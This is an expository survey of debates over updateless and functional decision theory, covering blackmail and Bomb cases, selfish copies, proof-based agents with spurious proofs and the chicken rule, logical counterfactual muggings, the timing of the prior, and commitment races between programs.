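A choice can be linked to a forecast even if the predictor never reproduces the person. Much of the argument therefore survives the objection that anyone thinking about the question can be sure she is real, because something that never runs doesn't think. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022), Soares separates a person from her decision algorithm. He imagines Omicron, Omega's little sister, who can't work out what someone will draw but can easily tell whether that person will take one box. Omicron's reasoning doesn't contain a person with experiences, but it does contain the person's way of handling a simple, abstract problem. This explains how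 a choice and a forecast could be linked, but not why an agent should still care about the forecast once she knows that she is in the other world.

### Good dispositions that produce bad acts

Critics can accept that a policy is the best one to have but deny that this makes each of its acts rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes someone whose indiscretion would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay asks her for $1, once. She is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz calls this advice insane because she has already received the demand and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

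Suppose ruin is as bad for her as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay. Then, by the same calculation as in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly approaches fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks she should pay even then. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

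Schwarz also questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. If two people have both received the demand, the one who pays does far better than the one who refuses, though the refuser may do better over their whole lives, counting how often each receives such demands. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should compare whole lives, but he doesn't think this makes it rational to refuse the demand.

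MacAskill generalizes this view. We can evaluate rules, motives, characters and dispositions as well as acts, and the best disposition need not produce the best acts. He compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. He suggests global CDT, which evaluates acts, dispositions and the rest by their own effects. If other people can tell what someone is like, she may do best to be disposed to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, even though defecting is the right act when she faces one. MacAskill doesn't think this makes the same thing both rational and irrational, since the disposition to cooperate is rational but the act of cooperating isn't.

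Demski replies that these distinctions clarify the disagreement but don't remove it. In his view, the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should produce the best acts. Global CDT gives up this connection. Its two verdicts are consistent, since one is about which disposition to have and the other is about which act to choose. But nobody can fully satisfy both, because someone who really has the cooperative disposition will cooperate.

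Schwarz suggests changing what agents want instead of how they decide. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose one clone minds the other's years in prison as much as her own. If the other stays silent, silence leads to two years in total and confessing leads to ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so CDT recommends it unless she is sure the other will confess. Similarly, a proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than pay has reason to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone.

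Schwarz concedes that such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks it practically never arises in a world like ours. Concern for others wouldn't lead an agent to pay Nesov's Omega either, unless that concern extended to what would have happened if the coin had landed heads.

### MacAskill's Bomb

In MacAskill's main example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The Left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put the bomb in Left only after predicting that she would take Right. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She learns from a note that the prediction was Right. She has a happy life, is the only person left in the universe, and will never again face a predicted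 choice.

MacAskill says that FDT recommends taking Left. Dai, in a comment on the case, pointed out that the answer depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she took it, and the real box contains a bomb only because the predictor made a mistake. In that case, how the agent responds to a bomb had no effect on the prediction, so UDT recommends taking Right.

The conflict arises if the simulated agent saw a bomb. To calculate from the prior, suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing $1 billion. She takes Left for free whenever she finds it empty, so the two policies differ only in what she does if she sees a bomb.

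| If she sees a bomb | Predictor judged her correctly | Predictor made a mistake | Expected loss under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, and she loses nothing | She burns to death | $10⁻¹⁵ |
| Take Right | She pays $100 | Left is empty, and she loses nothing | Just under $100 |

Once she has seen the bomb, taking Left costs the equivalent of $1 billion and taking Right costs $100.

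Under the prior, taking Left remains the better policy unless she considers the death worse than losing about $10²⁶. Someone who would not accept any chance of burning to death to save $100 should take Right on either calculation. The result also depends on the predictor's extreme accuracy. If she values the death as a $1 billion loss, Right is the better policy under the prior when the predictor fails more often than about once in ten million cases.

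Both sides can grant, for the sake of argument, that the prediction depended on how she would respond to a bomb, that someone who would take Left could expect to lose almost nothing, and that taking Left now will kill her. They disagree about a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain about the state of the world and about what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings the most utility. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact by saying that a similar principle for near certainty would serve just as well.

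Demski rejects the principle because he judges an act by the policy it belongs to, and judges the policy by the prior. He compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) similarly argues that out of 10²⁴ agents who would take Left, all but one can expect to live without paying. The post also quotes a comparison with people who boarded a plane that crashed.

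The agent in Bomb can still take Right, whereas the gambler can't withdraw the bet after losing and the passenger can't leave the plane in mid-air. These comparisons omit that important difference. A defender has to reply that the agent's freedom to take Right doesn't matter because an agent who would use it would almost always lose $100, which returns the argument to Guaranteed Payoffs.

Demski adds that whoever states a decision problem should be able to say how agents reliably come to be in it, and should judge them by how they do across that whole process. In Bomb, this process includes the predictor, so almost no agent who would take Left ever sees a bomb. If the story said only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, the choice would look the same as before to followers of CDT and EDT, but different to a follower of FDT. A critic can accept Demski's description of the process and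 still say that the agent in front of the bomb faces a different question.

Defenders and critics still disagree about FDT. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends it against Bomb and similar cases. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues against it and reports that even philosophers sympathetic to the LessWrong community complain about the community's decision theory. Isaacs and Levinstein think causal decision theorists can accuse FDT of giving wrong verdicts and perhaps of bad metaphysics, but not of choosing acts merely because they are good news.

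### Utilities for one's own world and for others

So far, the agent has cared about good outcomes equally wherever they occur. A commenter under *SUDT* proposed dropping this assumption and giving separate utilities to good and bad outcomes in the agent's own world and in worlds she knows she isn't in. If she doesn't care what happens in those other worlds, SUDT itself recommends H in Fallenstein's mugging.

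A little concern for the other world is enough to reverse this. Suppose saving her own world is worth 1 and saving the other is worth w. Answering H is worth 0.001 and answering T 0.999 × w, so T is better if w is above 1/999. In Nesov's original mugging, with a fair coin and smaller stakes, she should pay if she values a dollar in the heads world at more than a cent in the tails world.

The commenter concluded that SUDT doesn't solve the mugging by itself, because the answer depends on the utility function. He suggested that the theory might need a rule against selfish utilities, such as a veil of ignorance that keeps the decider from knowing which person she is.

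Fallenstein gave two replies. The first, which takes the comment literally, is that an agent's values are part of the problem and a decision theory should not correct them. But SUDT is still not neutral, because a completely selfless agent who updates will also answer H, trying to do the best for the world, whereas SUDT recommends T.

The second reply addresses what Fallenstein took to be the real point, that one can redescribe updating as a change in values. The agent keeps her prior, but gives the same fixed utility to every outcome in which nobody has the experience she is now having. In the mugging, she then makes the same choice as an agent who updates. Fallenstein admitted that anyone arguing from l-zombies therefore has to explain why an agent should use her ordinary utilities instead. One reason was that Fallenstein, when imagining being an l-zombie who could influence the real world,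 still cared about what happened there.

#### When updating is equivalent to indifference

Fallenstein's other reason was that the two procedures come apart when a choice affects whether the agent has the experience at all. Let q(π) be the prior probability that she reaches her present situation if she follows policy π, and V(π) the expected utility of π after she updates on being there. If every outcome in which she doesn't reach the situation has utility c, the expected utility of the policy under the prior is

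q(π) × V(π) + (1 − q(π)) × c

If q is the same for every policy, the formula ranks policies as V does, whatever the value of c. Updating is then equivalent to not caring what happens in worlds where she isn't in this situation. The equivalence holds in Fallenstein's mugging because the probability that she hears the coin fell heads is 0.001 whichever policy she follows.

It fails in Bomb because an agent who would take Left almost never sees a bomb. If she updates, she takes Right, but if she is merely indifferent, her choice depends on c. With utilities in dollars, a policy of taking Left is worth about c and a policy of taking Right about −100, so she takes Left whenever c is above about −100. If she counts not seeing the bomb as losing nothing, c is 0, so she takes Left and burns. An agent can therefore be indifferent to what happens in other worlds and still follow the plan that MacAskill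 finds absurd.

Fallenstein found it suspicious that c affects the choice, since ordinary updating uses no such number. If an agent adopts these utilities only to express her intuitions about updating, she has no way to decide what c should be.

Fallenstein later described a case in which the equivalence holds and both procedures give bizarre advice. Humanity has either thrived or died out, with equal probability. Omega gives the agent a button only if humanity thrived and Omega predicted that she would press it, or if humanity died out and Omega predicted that she wouldn't. Pressing the button harms her. Suppose a thriving humanity is worth 1,000, extinction is worth 0, the harm subtracts 1, and Omega makes no mistakes.

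| Policy | Value under the prior | Value after updating on having the button |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 499.5 | 999 |
| Don't press | 500 | 0 |

Pressing can't save humanity and only hurts her, and the calculation under the prior reflects this. An agent who updates presses anyway, because after updating she expects to be in the world where humanity thrived. She has the button with probability 0.5 under either policy, so the agent who is indifferent to other worlds presses too.

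The case counts against updating only when the agent also treats its choice as evidence about the world, as with the million people. A follower of CDT who updates would not press the button, because pressing it doesn't cause humanity to thrive.

### Copies who each care about themselves

Commenting on *SUDT*, Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT handles the mugging correctly, because the theory is incompatible with a common kind of selfishness. If a selfish person is copied, each copy will care more about herself than about the other, whereas copies of a UDT agent have the same utility function and so agree on how much weight to give each copy's interests.

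Suppose each copy can take $10 for herself at a cost of $15 to the other. Two selfish copies who consider only what their own acts cause will both take the money, and each will end up $5 poorer. An agent that follows UDT and values the copies' total wealth will refuse. One could also write a utility function that counts only copy 1's money, but then copy 2 would also try to enrich copy 1. UDT's utility function is defined over histories of the world, which don't mark anyone as "me". SUDT has the same limitation, because its outcomes depend only on the world and the policy.

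In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai lists three ways to design a selfish agent. Its utility could depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent, the option UDT allows. Or its utility function could change as it learns. A fixed description doesn't capture ordinary selfishness if two later copies of the agent both fit it.

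One commenter argued that an AI able to modify itself would not stay selfish, because before being copied it would want both copies to share its current values. Dai doubted this. He suggested that the agent might value being selfish, or might not need to change if agents with conflicting aims could learn to cooperate.

Selfishness also gives the agent in Bomb a reason to take Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. Dai imagines her thinking that if she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her. A person who cares only about herself should therefore take Right, but under UDT she must also count the benefit that the simulation's choice brings to the real agent.

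Another commenter answered that even this selfish person would have committed to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but thought she could reply that she had made no such commitment and that, given her values, it was rational to take Right. He didn't know how to answer her without showing that such values are mistaken. The commenter then proposed that she adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only people who have seen the bomb without having committed, which also leads her to take Right. Dai accepted the reasoning but noted that she would no longer be selfish in the usual way and might hesitate to adopt such unfamiliar values. He considered this a problem for humans, since he saw no sense in building an AI with selfish values of this kind.

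### Keeping a commitment

The selfish person's reply to Dai's commenter depends on whether she has committed herself. A reading from July 2026 makes this the main question and places the dispute outside decision theory. Its proposer starts from the fact that nearly everyone would want to commit in advance to refusing blackmail or paying Omega. A person can therefore make one general commitment now, to act in future as she would have wanted to commit herself to act. Decision theory can still be used to judge which act is rational, with a separate theory for what the commitment requires. Someone who takes Left in Bomb is then keeping her earlier commitment, much as a person gets up early because she decided to the night before.

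This gives much the same advice as UDT without requiring anyone to call burning to death the rational choice. It also fits MacAskill's complaint that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". But it turns part of the dispute into the psychological question of whether a decision made years ago could still motivate someone who is looking at the bomb.

Meacham's theory applies even if the agent never made a commitment, as long as she would have made it at the outset. It therefore covers Nesov's agent, who never had the chance to commit. The commitment reading can't explain why a commitment she never made should bind her, unless she had already made the general commitment.

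### Stastny's four motives

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny (2023) asks why someone who doesn't already follow UDT would act as it recommends. The answers matter most for an agent who is "born into" a problem, meaning she had no chance to commit beforehand.

| Motive | Does it give an agent born into the mugging a reason to pay? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
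| A general commitment to act as she would have wanted to commit | No | It covers only what happens after she commits |
| Concern for what happens in other worlds | Yes, if she finds it likely enough that the other world exists | It doesn't work for a standard follower of CDT |
| Suspicion that she is in Omega's simulation | Yes, even under CDT | The simulation may differ from her |
| Rejection of the other theories | Yes, if she adopts UDT itself | She has to choose a prior and a precise version of the theory |

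If the agent followed CDT when she made the general commitment, it covers only predictions that Omega had not yet made, but if she followed EDT, it can cover earlier ones too. A commenter under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) accepts that not updating is justified only by its expected future benefits, and that someone who expects none might as well update. The agent in Bomb will never face another prediction, so if she hasn't already committed, she can take Right.

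An agent can care about other worlds without an earlier commitment, but for that concern to affect her choice, she must be able to infer something from the choice about what happens there. Paying Omega has no effect in the heads world, so a standard follower of CDT can keep her $100 however much she cares about that world.

Suspecting that she is in a simulation can change her choice, as it can in Newcomb's problem, but here she must also doubt Omega's statement that the coin really fell tails. Stastny also points out that simulating a large mind takes a lot of computation, so Omega may use a rough model that behaves differently. Or it might simulate an agent with the same algorithm but different aims. If the real agent wants paperclips and the simulated one wants staplers, Omega can still learn how the algorithm responds, but neither agent has a reason to help the other. This is mainly a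 problem for followers of CDT.

Stastny thinks the case for UDT gets most of its force from the last motive, particularly from doubts about self-locating beliefs. Theories that use such beliefs can be vulnerable to Dutch books, sets of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Stastny notes that there are Dutch books against EDT combined with thirder beliefs and against CDT combined with halfer beliefs. UDT avoids them because it doesn't use self-locating beliefs to choose. A commenter replied that anyone who wants to know which world is actual must still decide how likely she was to find herself existing in each. UDT lets an agent choose without deciding this, but she still has to decide it if she wants to know how the coin fell.

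## Where the outcome function and the prior come from

In Fallenstein's problems, whoever states the problem supplies the outcome function and the prior. An agent that meets Omega without a problem statement has to work them out for itself.

The outcome function is hard to find because the agent is part of the world that the function describes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner, a "dualistic" agent because it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only in set ways. SUDT is similar in that its outcome function, o(ω, π), takes the policy as a separate argument, as if someone could remove the agent from the world and put another in its place.

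One LessWrong contributor argued for writing every decision problem like this, with a world program that receives the agent's strategy as an argument and refers to the agent nowhere else. Another asked what happens if the world contains a copy of the agent's code with every name changed, running in an emulator inside a browser on a second emulated machine. The world then depends on the agent's decision, but nothing in the world program marks where. A puzzle's inventor can rule out such copies by stipulation, which isn't possible for the real world.

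Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, pointed out that the agent in UDT controls programs that have no parameters, so their code already determines their output. Slepnev had just described an agent that controls such programs by searching for proofs, even though this sounds impossible.

### Proofs about one's own action

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes two deterministic programs, world() and agent(). The world program calls agent() one or more times and returns a utility, while agent() returns an action. The agent has the source code of both programs and follows three steps.

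1. Search all formal proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
2. Pick the theorem with the highest u.
3. Return the a in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking only the opaque box and action 2 be taking both. Two theorems follow from the code of world() alone. If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000, and if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1.

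One commenter asked what the proof search adds to the simpler method of replacing every call to agent() with a constant and seeing which constant gives the best result. Slepnev admitted that it adds little in simple worlds. But if world() calls a second program, agent2(), that provably returns the same value as agent(), the proof search can take that equality into account, which the simpler method can't do.

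Proof search partly answers the objection that a programmer settles UDT1's choice in advance by having the predictor run either S or a separate routine S1. If S1 has the same code as S, a proof-searching agent can prove that their outputs match, so it takes one box whichever routine the predictor runs. The agent still misses any link it can't prove within its search limit.

#### Conditionals with false premises

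If the agent returns 1, then "agent() = 2" is false. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000" is also true. Schwarz raised this difficulty about reasoning from impossible premises. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles and try to formalize reasoning about them, once with proof search and once with graphs.

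A theorem of this kind can't lead Slepnev's agent to take both boxes as long as the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Any theorem the agent acts on has a true premise, because acting on it makes the premise true. If the agent found a proof that taking both boxes yields a billion, it would return 2 and world() would return 1,000, so the system would have proved a falsehood.

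After finding the two theorems, the agent can't go on to infer that it will return 1 and therefore won't return 2. That inference would create another problem, because the agent could then prove anything about returning 2. But to make it, the agent would have to know that no proof of a higher utility exists, which requires knowing that its proof system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

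These arguments rule out theorems that overstate the payoff of an untaken action, but they don't by themselves rule out theorems that understate it. Suppose the search finds only that taking one box yields $5 and that taking both yields $1,000. The agent takes both, and the theorem about taking one box is then true because its premise is false.

In the simple Newcomb program, the genuine theorem about one box prevents this. Together with the $5 theorem, it implies that the agent doesn't take one box, which makes it possible to prove that taking one box yields any sum. The agent would then act on the largest sum, and the system would again have proved something false. If proof length is limited, though, this argument works only when all of these proofs are short enough to find.

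M, Dai's subroutine for mathematical intuition, has a similar weakness. A commenter imagined an agent that uses probabilities in a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. M assigns 99% probability to both "action 1 yields 1" and "action 2 yields 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, which makes both conditionals true, the first only because the agent doesn't take action 1. Checking that M assigns high probabilities to truths is therefore not enough to make it safe.

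#### A valid proof for the worse action

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that chooses badly because of a valid proof. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent gets its proofs from another program, Q, and takes any action that a valid proof shows to be best. Q searches for a proof that the agent gets 5 if it takes action 1 and at most 5 if it doesn't.

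Suppose Q finds a proof of X. The agent checks the proof, accepts it and takes action 1. It gets 5, so the first part of X is true. The second part is a conditional with a false premise, so it is also true, even though the other action would give 10. X is therefore true if it is provable, and the proof system can verify this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if X is provable, then X is true" also proves X. So a proof of X exists, Q finds it, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

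Nesov commented that Q differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in ignoring the honest proofs. Slepnev added that a programmer could produce the same failure by accident. If the world performs a long calculation before paying out the 10, an honest proof has to include the steps of that calculation, while the misleading proof can be short because it leaves them out. A searcher that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the misleading proof first.

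### Acting against a proof

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes a fix that Slepnev and Nesov worked out. Let S be a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers). The agent now follows these steps.

1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if the agent takes a, the utility is u".
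3. Take the action with the highest u.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe." If S proved that the agent won't take a, the agent would take a, and S would have proved a falsehood. Because the agent's code includes this step, a sound S never proves that the agent won't take a, and the agent never has to carry the step out.

The step removes the misleading conditionals. In Newcomb's problem, S proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If S also proved that taking one box yields $42, the two theorems together would imply that the agent doesn't take one box, and the agent would then take one box. So S proves exactly one utility for each action. The same reasoning shows that S doesn't prove X in the game with 5 and 10. S proves from the world's code that action 2 yields 10. If S also proved X, the two theorems would imply that the agent doesn't take action 2, and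 the agent would then take it.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any program will eventually stop. A program that searches for a proof of a statement stops only if there is one, so the agent can use the oracle to check at once whether S proves the statement. Without an oracle, the programmer has to limit the length of proofs, and nothing in the world program determines the limit. An agent that searches without a limit might find a misleading conditional first and stop there. With the oracle, one can define the best action relative to S as the one that S proves to be best, and the agent takes it whenever it exists.

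No ordinary program can do what the oracle does, so the model defines good choice but doesn't show how to build an agent. It also fails when S proves no utility for some action. Slepnev expected this to happen often in games where the players differ. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) translates the agent into modal logic, which can express what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. A version called modal UDT doesn't need the first step. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering.

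*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) still lists the right definition of such conditionals as an open problem. Dai also notes that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and treat its links with other agents as mathematical problems. Humans can't do this, and he doesn't know how they should reason about such links.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

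True theorems can also cause problems. In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute, rather than on a simulation. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

The agent runs the simulation and learns the prediction. Its choice now seems to make no difference to the contents of the opaque box, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might have treated the prediction as dependent on its choice and won $1,000,000.

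Slepnev restated the problem in terms of proof search. The agent searches proofs up to length M. The predictor searches only up to a much smaller length N, but it has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent.

- The agent has time to prove that the opaque box contains some sum X, so it will prove that one box yields X and that both yield X + $1,000.
- To take one box, it would also need a proof that one box yields more than X + $1,000.
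- If it then took one box, its system would have proved two different payoffs for what it actually did, which a consistent system can't do.

The predictor concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and it is right.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) compares this with a case where the agent does well. Both cases use Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, a stronger system of axioms for set theory that can prove PA is sound. The agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst, as in modal UDT.

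| What the agent searches | What the predictor searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs | One box | $1,000,000 |
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. It relies on the soundness of PA to show that it takes one box if PA proves it does, and on PA's ability to check any finished computation step by step to show the converse. So it knows that taking one box fills the box, without first finding out whether the box is full.

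In the second case, the agent's unlimited search includes a complete check of what the predictor did. If the predictor filled the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the predictor left it empty, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and finds nothing better. The agent takes both boxes either way, and the predictor can prove this quickly.

A commenter on the second case partly defends the agent. The agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps the agent should take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields nothing and fails to prove that it yields $1,000,000.

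An SUDT agent would take one box here, because its outcome function would give $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. One contributor thought Drescher's problem was flawed because a predictor should respond only to the agent's policy, never to the decision theory behind it. But the predictor uses the decision theory only as a shortcut to finding out what the agent will do. Another contributor thought the original agent could safely find the proof about the prediction, but went wrong by using it, which in effect meant updating on a piece of mathematics.

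### A coin made of arithmetic

A logically updateless agent ignores both its observations and the results of calculations when it rates policies. The usual test is a counterfactual mugging in which a digit of π replaces the coin.

Suppose Omega would have given the agent $10,000 if the millionth digit of π had been even, provided that she would pay $100 if it was odd. Omega tells her that the digit is odd, and she checks the calculation.

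| When she fixes her prior | Probability that the digit is even | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calculating the digit | 0.5 | $4,950 | $0 |
| After calculating it | 0 | −$100 | $0 |

An ordinary coin could have landed either way, so both results belong in the list of possible worlds. The digit of π has only one possible value, even though the agent once hadn't calculated it. To give "even" a probability of 0.5, she therefore has to include a mathematically impossible world in her list. SUDT has no rule for deciding whether to include such worlds.

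Dai made the problem harder with two agents, one that values only paperclips and one that values only staples. Omega gives control of the universe to the paperclip maker if the digit is odd and to the staple maker if it is even. The agent given control can make 10¹⁰ of the item it values, but if it hands over control, the other agent can make 10²⁰ of its own item. The digit turns out to be odd, and the staple maker asks the paperclip maker to give up the universe, arguing that both would have agreed to this before either knew the digit.

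Beforehand, the exchange was worth 0.5 × 10²⁰ paperclips to the paperclip maker and keeping control was worth 0.5 × 10¹⁰. Now the exchange is worth nothing to it and keeping control is worth 10¹⁰.

One participant replied that the two agents should coordinate using whatever they both know. Both know the digit, so the paperclip maker should keep control. Dai then asked what the paperclip maker would have done if Omega had explained the rules before it could calculate the digit, and had offered to replace it with an agent that would later give up control. Accepting seems right, since it raises the expected number of paperclips ten-billionfold. But that means an agent that would keep control after calculating the digit would replace itself as soon as it could, and UDT was supposed to remove that kind of instability. The other participant changed sides more than once and concluded that neither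 answer was satisfactory, and Dai was equally unsure.

A third participant argued for paying because about half of all such digits are even and half are odd, so an agent that always pays does well against a reasonable range of Omegas. The objection was that this replaces a problem about one digit with a problem about many. The answer may depend on how Omega chose the digit. If it picked a place in π at random, the digit is even in half of the possible worlds, and SUDT recommends paying without any impossible worlds. If it always used the millionth digit, the difficulty remains.

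### How early to fix the prior

An agent with a prior from before it learned arithmetic could still add up a bill, because its policy can be to do the calculation and act on the result, as in the urn example. The early prior matters when the agent makes sacrifices for the sake of worlds that its calculations have ruled out.

Suppose Omega asks for $100 and explains that it would have paid $10,000 if 2 + 2 had been 5. By the same calculation as in Nesov's mugging, paying is the better policy if the prior gives 2 + 2 = 5 a probability above 1 in 101. An agent that fixed its prior before doing any arithmetic might therefore give up $100 because it once didn't know that 2 + 2 = 4.

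An agent that fixes its prior late avoids this but gives up the gains of not updating. It refuses to pay once it has calculated the digit of π, and it takes both boxes and loses the million once it has simulated Drescher's predictor. In Drescher's problem, the agent would do best to choose its policy after learning how the predictor reasons in general but before working out the prediction. Such a stage may exist, because the predictor's own reasoning is short and the full simulation is long. But the same stage might not suit the next problem.

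In 2023, Dai wrote that "it's not clear how to make the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness work". Martín Soto replied that he and Demski had spent several months trying to formalise it with logical inductors, which are procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them with further computation, and had run into some of the problems Dai listed. In 2024, Soto argued that not updating is a matter of degree. An agent must decide which information to use when it chooses its commitments, and using more information makes the commitments better informed but preserves less of the strategic advantage.

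#### Facts about oneself

The agent must also decide which facts about herself to include in her prior. A puzzle on Dai's list shows why this matters. In a large population, most agents follow UDT and a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and her partner gets 0.

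If 90% of the agents follow UDT, they average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 by cooperating with everyone, which is better than the 2 they would get if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, so a CDT agent in this population would not choose to become a UDT agent. Dai thinks this undermines a major argument for UDT, that agents with other theories would choose to adopt it.

A commenter asked what would happen if everyone followed UDT, with 99% in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. An agent whose prior already includes the fact that she is in a red room can reason that her group would gain by defecting against the majority. She would average 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 2 = 4.97, compared with 3 if everyone cooperates.

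If she only learns the colour later, her policy has to cover both rooms, and she rates it by what an agent in an unknown room can expect. With defection in red rooms, the blue agents average 2.97, and the expectation before learning the colour is

0.99 × 2.97 + 0.01 × 4.97 = 2.99

This is slightly worse than 3, so she cooperates in either room. She has the same theory, payoffs and evidence in both cases, but acts differently depending on whether the colour of her room was part of the prior or an observation.

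#### Possibilities missing from the prior

An early prior may also omit possibilities that the agent hadn't thought of. In 2023, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed open-minded updatelessness for agents in this position. Such an agent keeps its plan when it learns which of the known possibilities is true. When it becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include that possibility, then chooses the plan that is best under the revised prior.

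Suppose an agent has committed to refusing all threats because it assumed that anyone who makes one has first predicted its response. It then realises that some threateners never predict anything. Under the proposal, it can reconsider the commitment taking such threateners into account, but it still can't use the fact that it is now facing one. The distinction between learning a fact and becoming aware of a possibility is less clear for mathematical discoveries. Noticing a new argument might count as either, and the agent's commitments would depend on which.

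A real agent can't list every situation in advance either, let alone compare all the policies for them. In 2024, Alex Appel published a series of posts on UDT1.01, a version between UDT1 and UDT1.1. In UDT1.01, the agent chooses step by step and considers how each choice affects what happens in other situations. This approach relies on local affineness, the condition that the combined effect of small policy changes in several situations is close to the sum of their separate effects.

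The coin game with $10 and $20 shows why the changes must be small. If the agent asks for $10 on both sides, switching only one side to $20 loses $10. Adding the two losses gives a predicted loss of $20 for switching both, but switching both actually gains $10. An agent that chooses step by step can therefore stay at $10 on both sides, which is a local optimum.

### The race to commit first

An agent is under pressure to fix its policy early when other agents are also choosing commitments. Suppose two programs read each other's code, and each asks for a whole number of dollars up to 10. If the requests total 10 or less, each program gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Two identical programs that look for a fair division can each ask for 5. But if a program faces a trivial one that always asks for 9, it can do no better than ask for 1.

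| | Other program responds | Other program always asks for 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the other program | $5 each | $1, and the other gets $9 |
| Always ask for 9 | $9, and the other gets $1 | Nothing for either |

If the other program commits to 9 with probability c, committing is worth 9 × (1 − c) dollars and responding is worth 5 − 4c dollars, so committing is better whenever c is below 80%. If both programs commit 80% of the time, they get nothing in 64% of games and average $1.80 each, while they would get $5 each if neither committed.

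This is a commitment race. Among people, the winner is whoever makes a credible commitment first. Two programs that read each other's code have no shared clock, so the winner is the one that fixes its policy after less reasoning. Dai therefore describes the race as extending into logical time, which measures how far a calculation has progressed. A program that works out what its opponent will do treats the opponent's demand as a fact and adapts to it, much as the powerful agent adapts to Drescher's predictor. It would have done better to commit before thinking about the opponent, but that is also when it has the least information about whether the opponent is doing the same.

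As in the blackmail case, a policy of refusing is a partial defence, because a rival that predicts the refusal has no reason to leave programs that ask for 9 where the agent will encounter them. If the rival would have left them anyway, the agent loses $1 by refusing and gains nothing. The right policy depends on whether the agent's policy affects the rival's choice, so the agent needs an outcome function to decide. Refusing also doesn't help two agents that both commit early to asking for 9 and never back down.

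Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, outlined a different approach in the discussion of Dai's post. Her agents first demand their best possible payoff, then gradually lower their demands. Once a group can guarantee what its members demand, it fixes its strategy and the remaining agents continue. In the prisoner's dilemma, two very similar agents cooperate, but if one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other, both may defect. In games where each player wants the other to give way, the agent that lowers its demands more slowly gets its way more often, so an agent can still gain by being stubborn. Kosoy called the work half-baked and withdrew some of her earlier claims about it.

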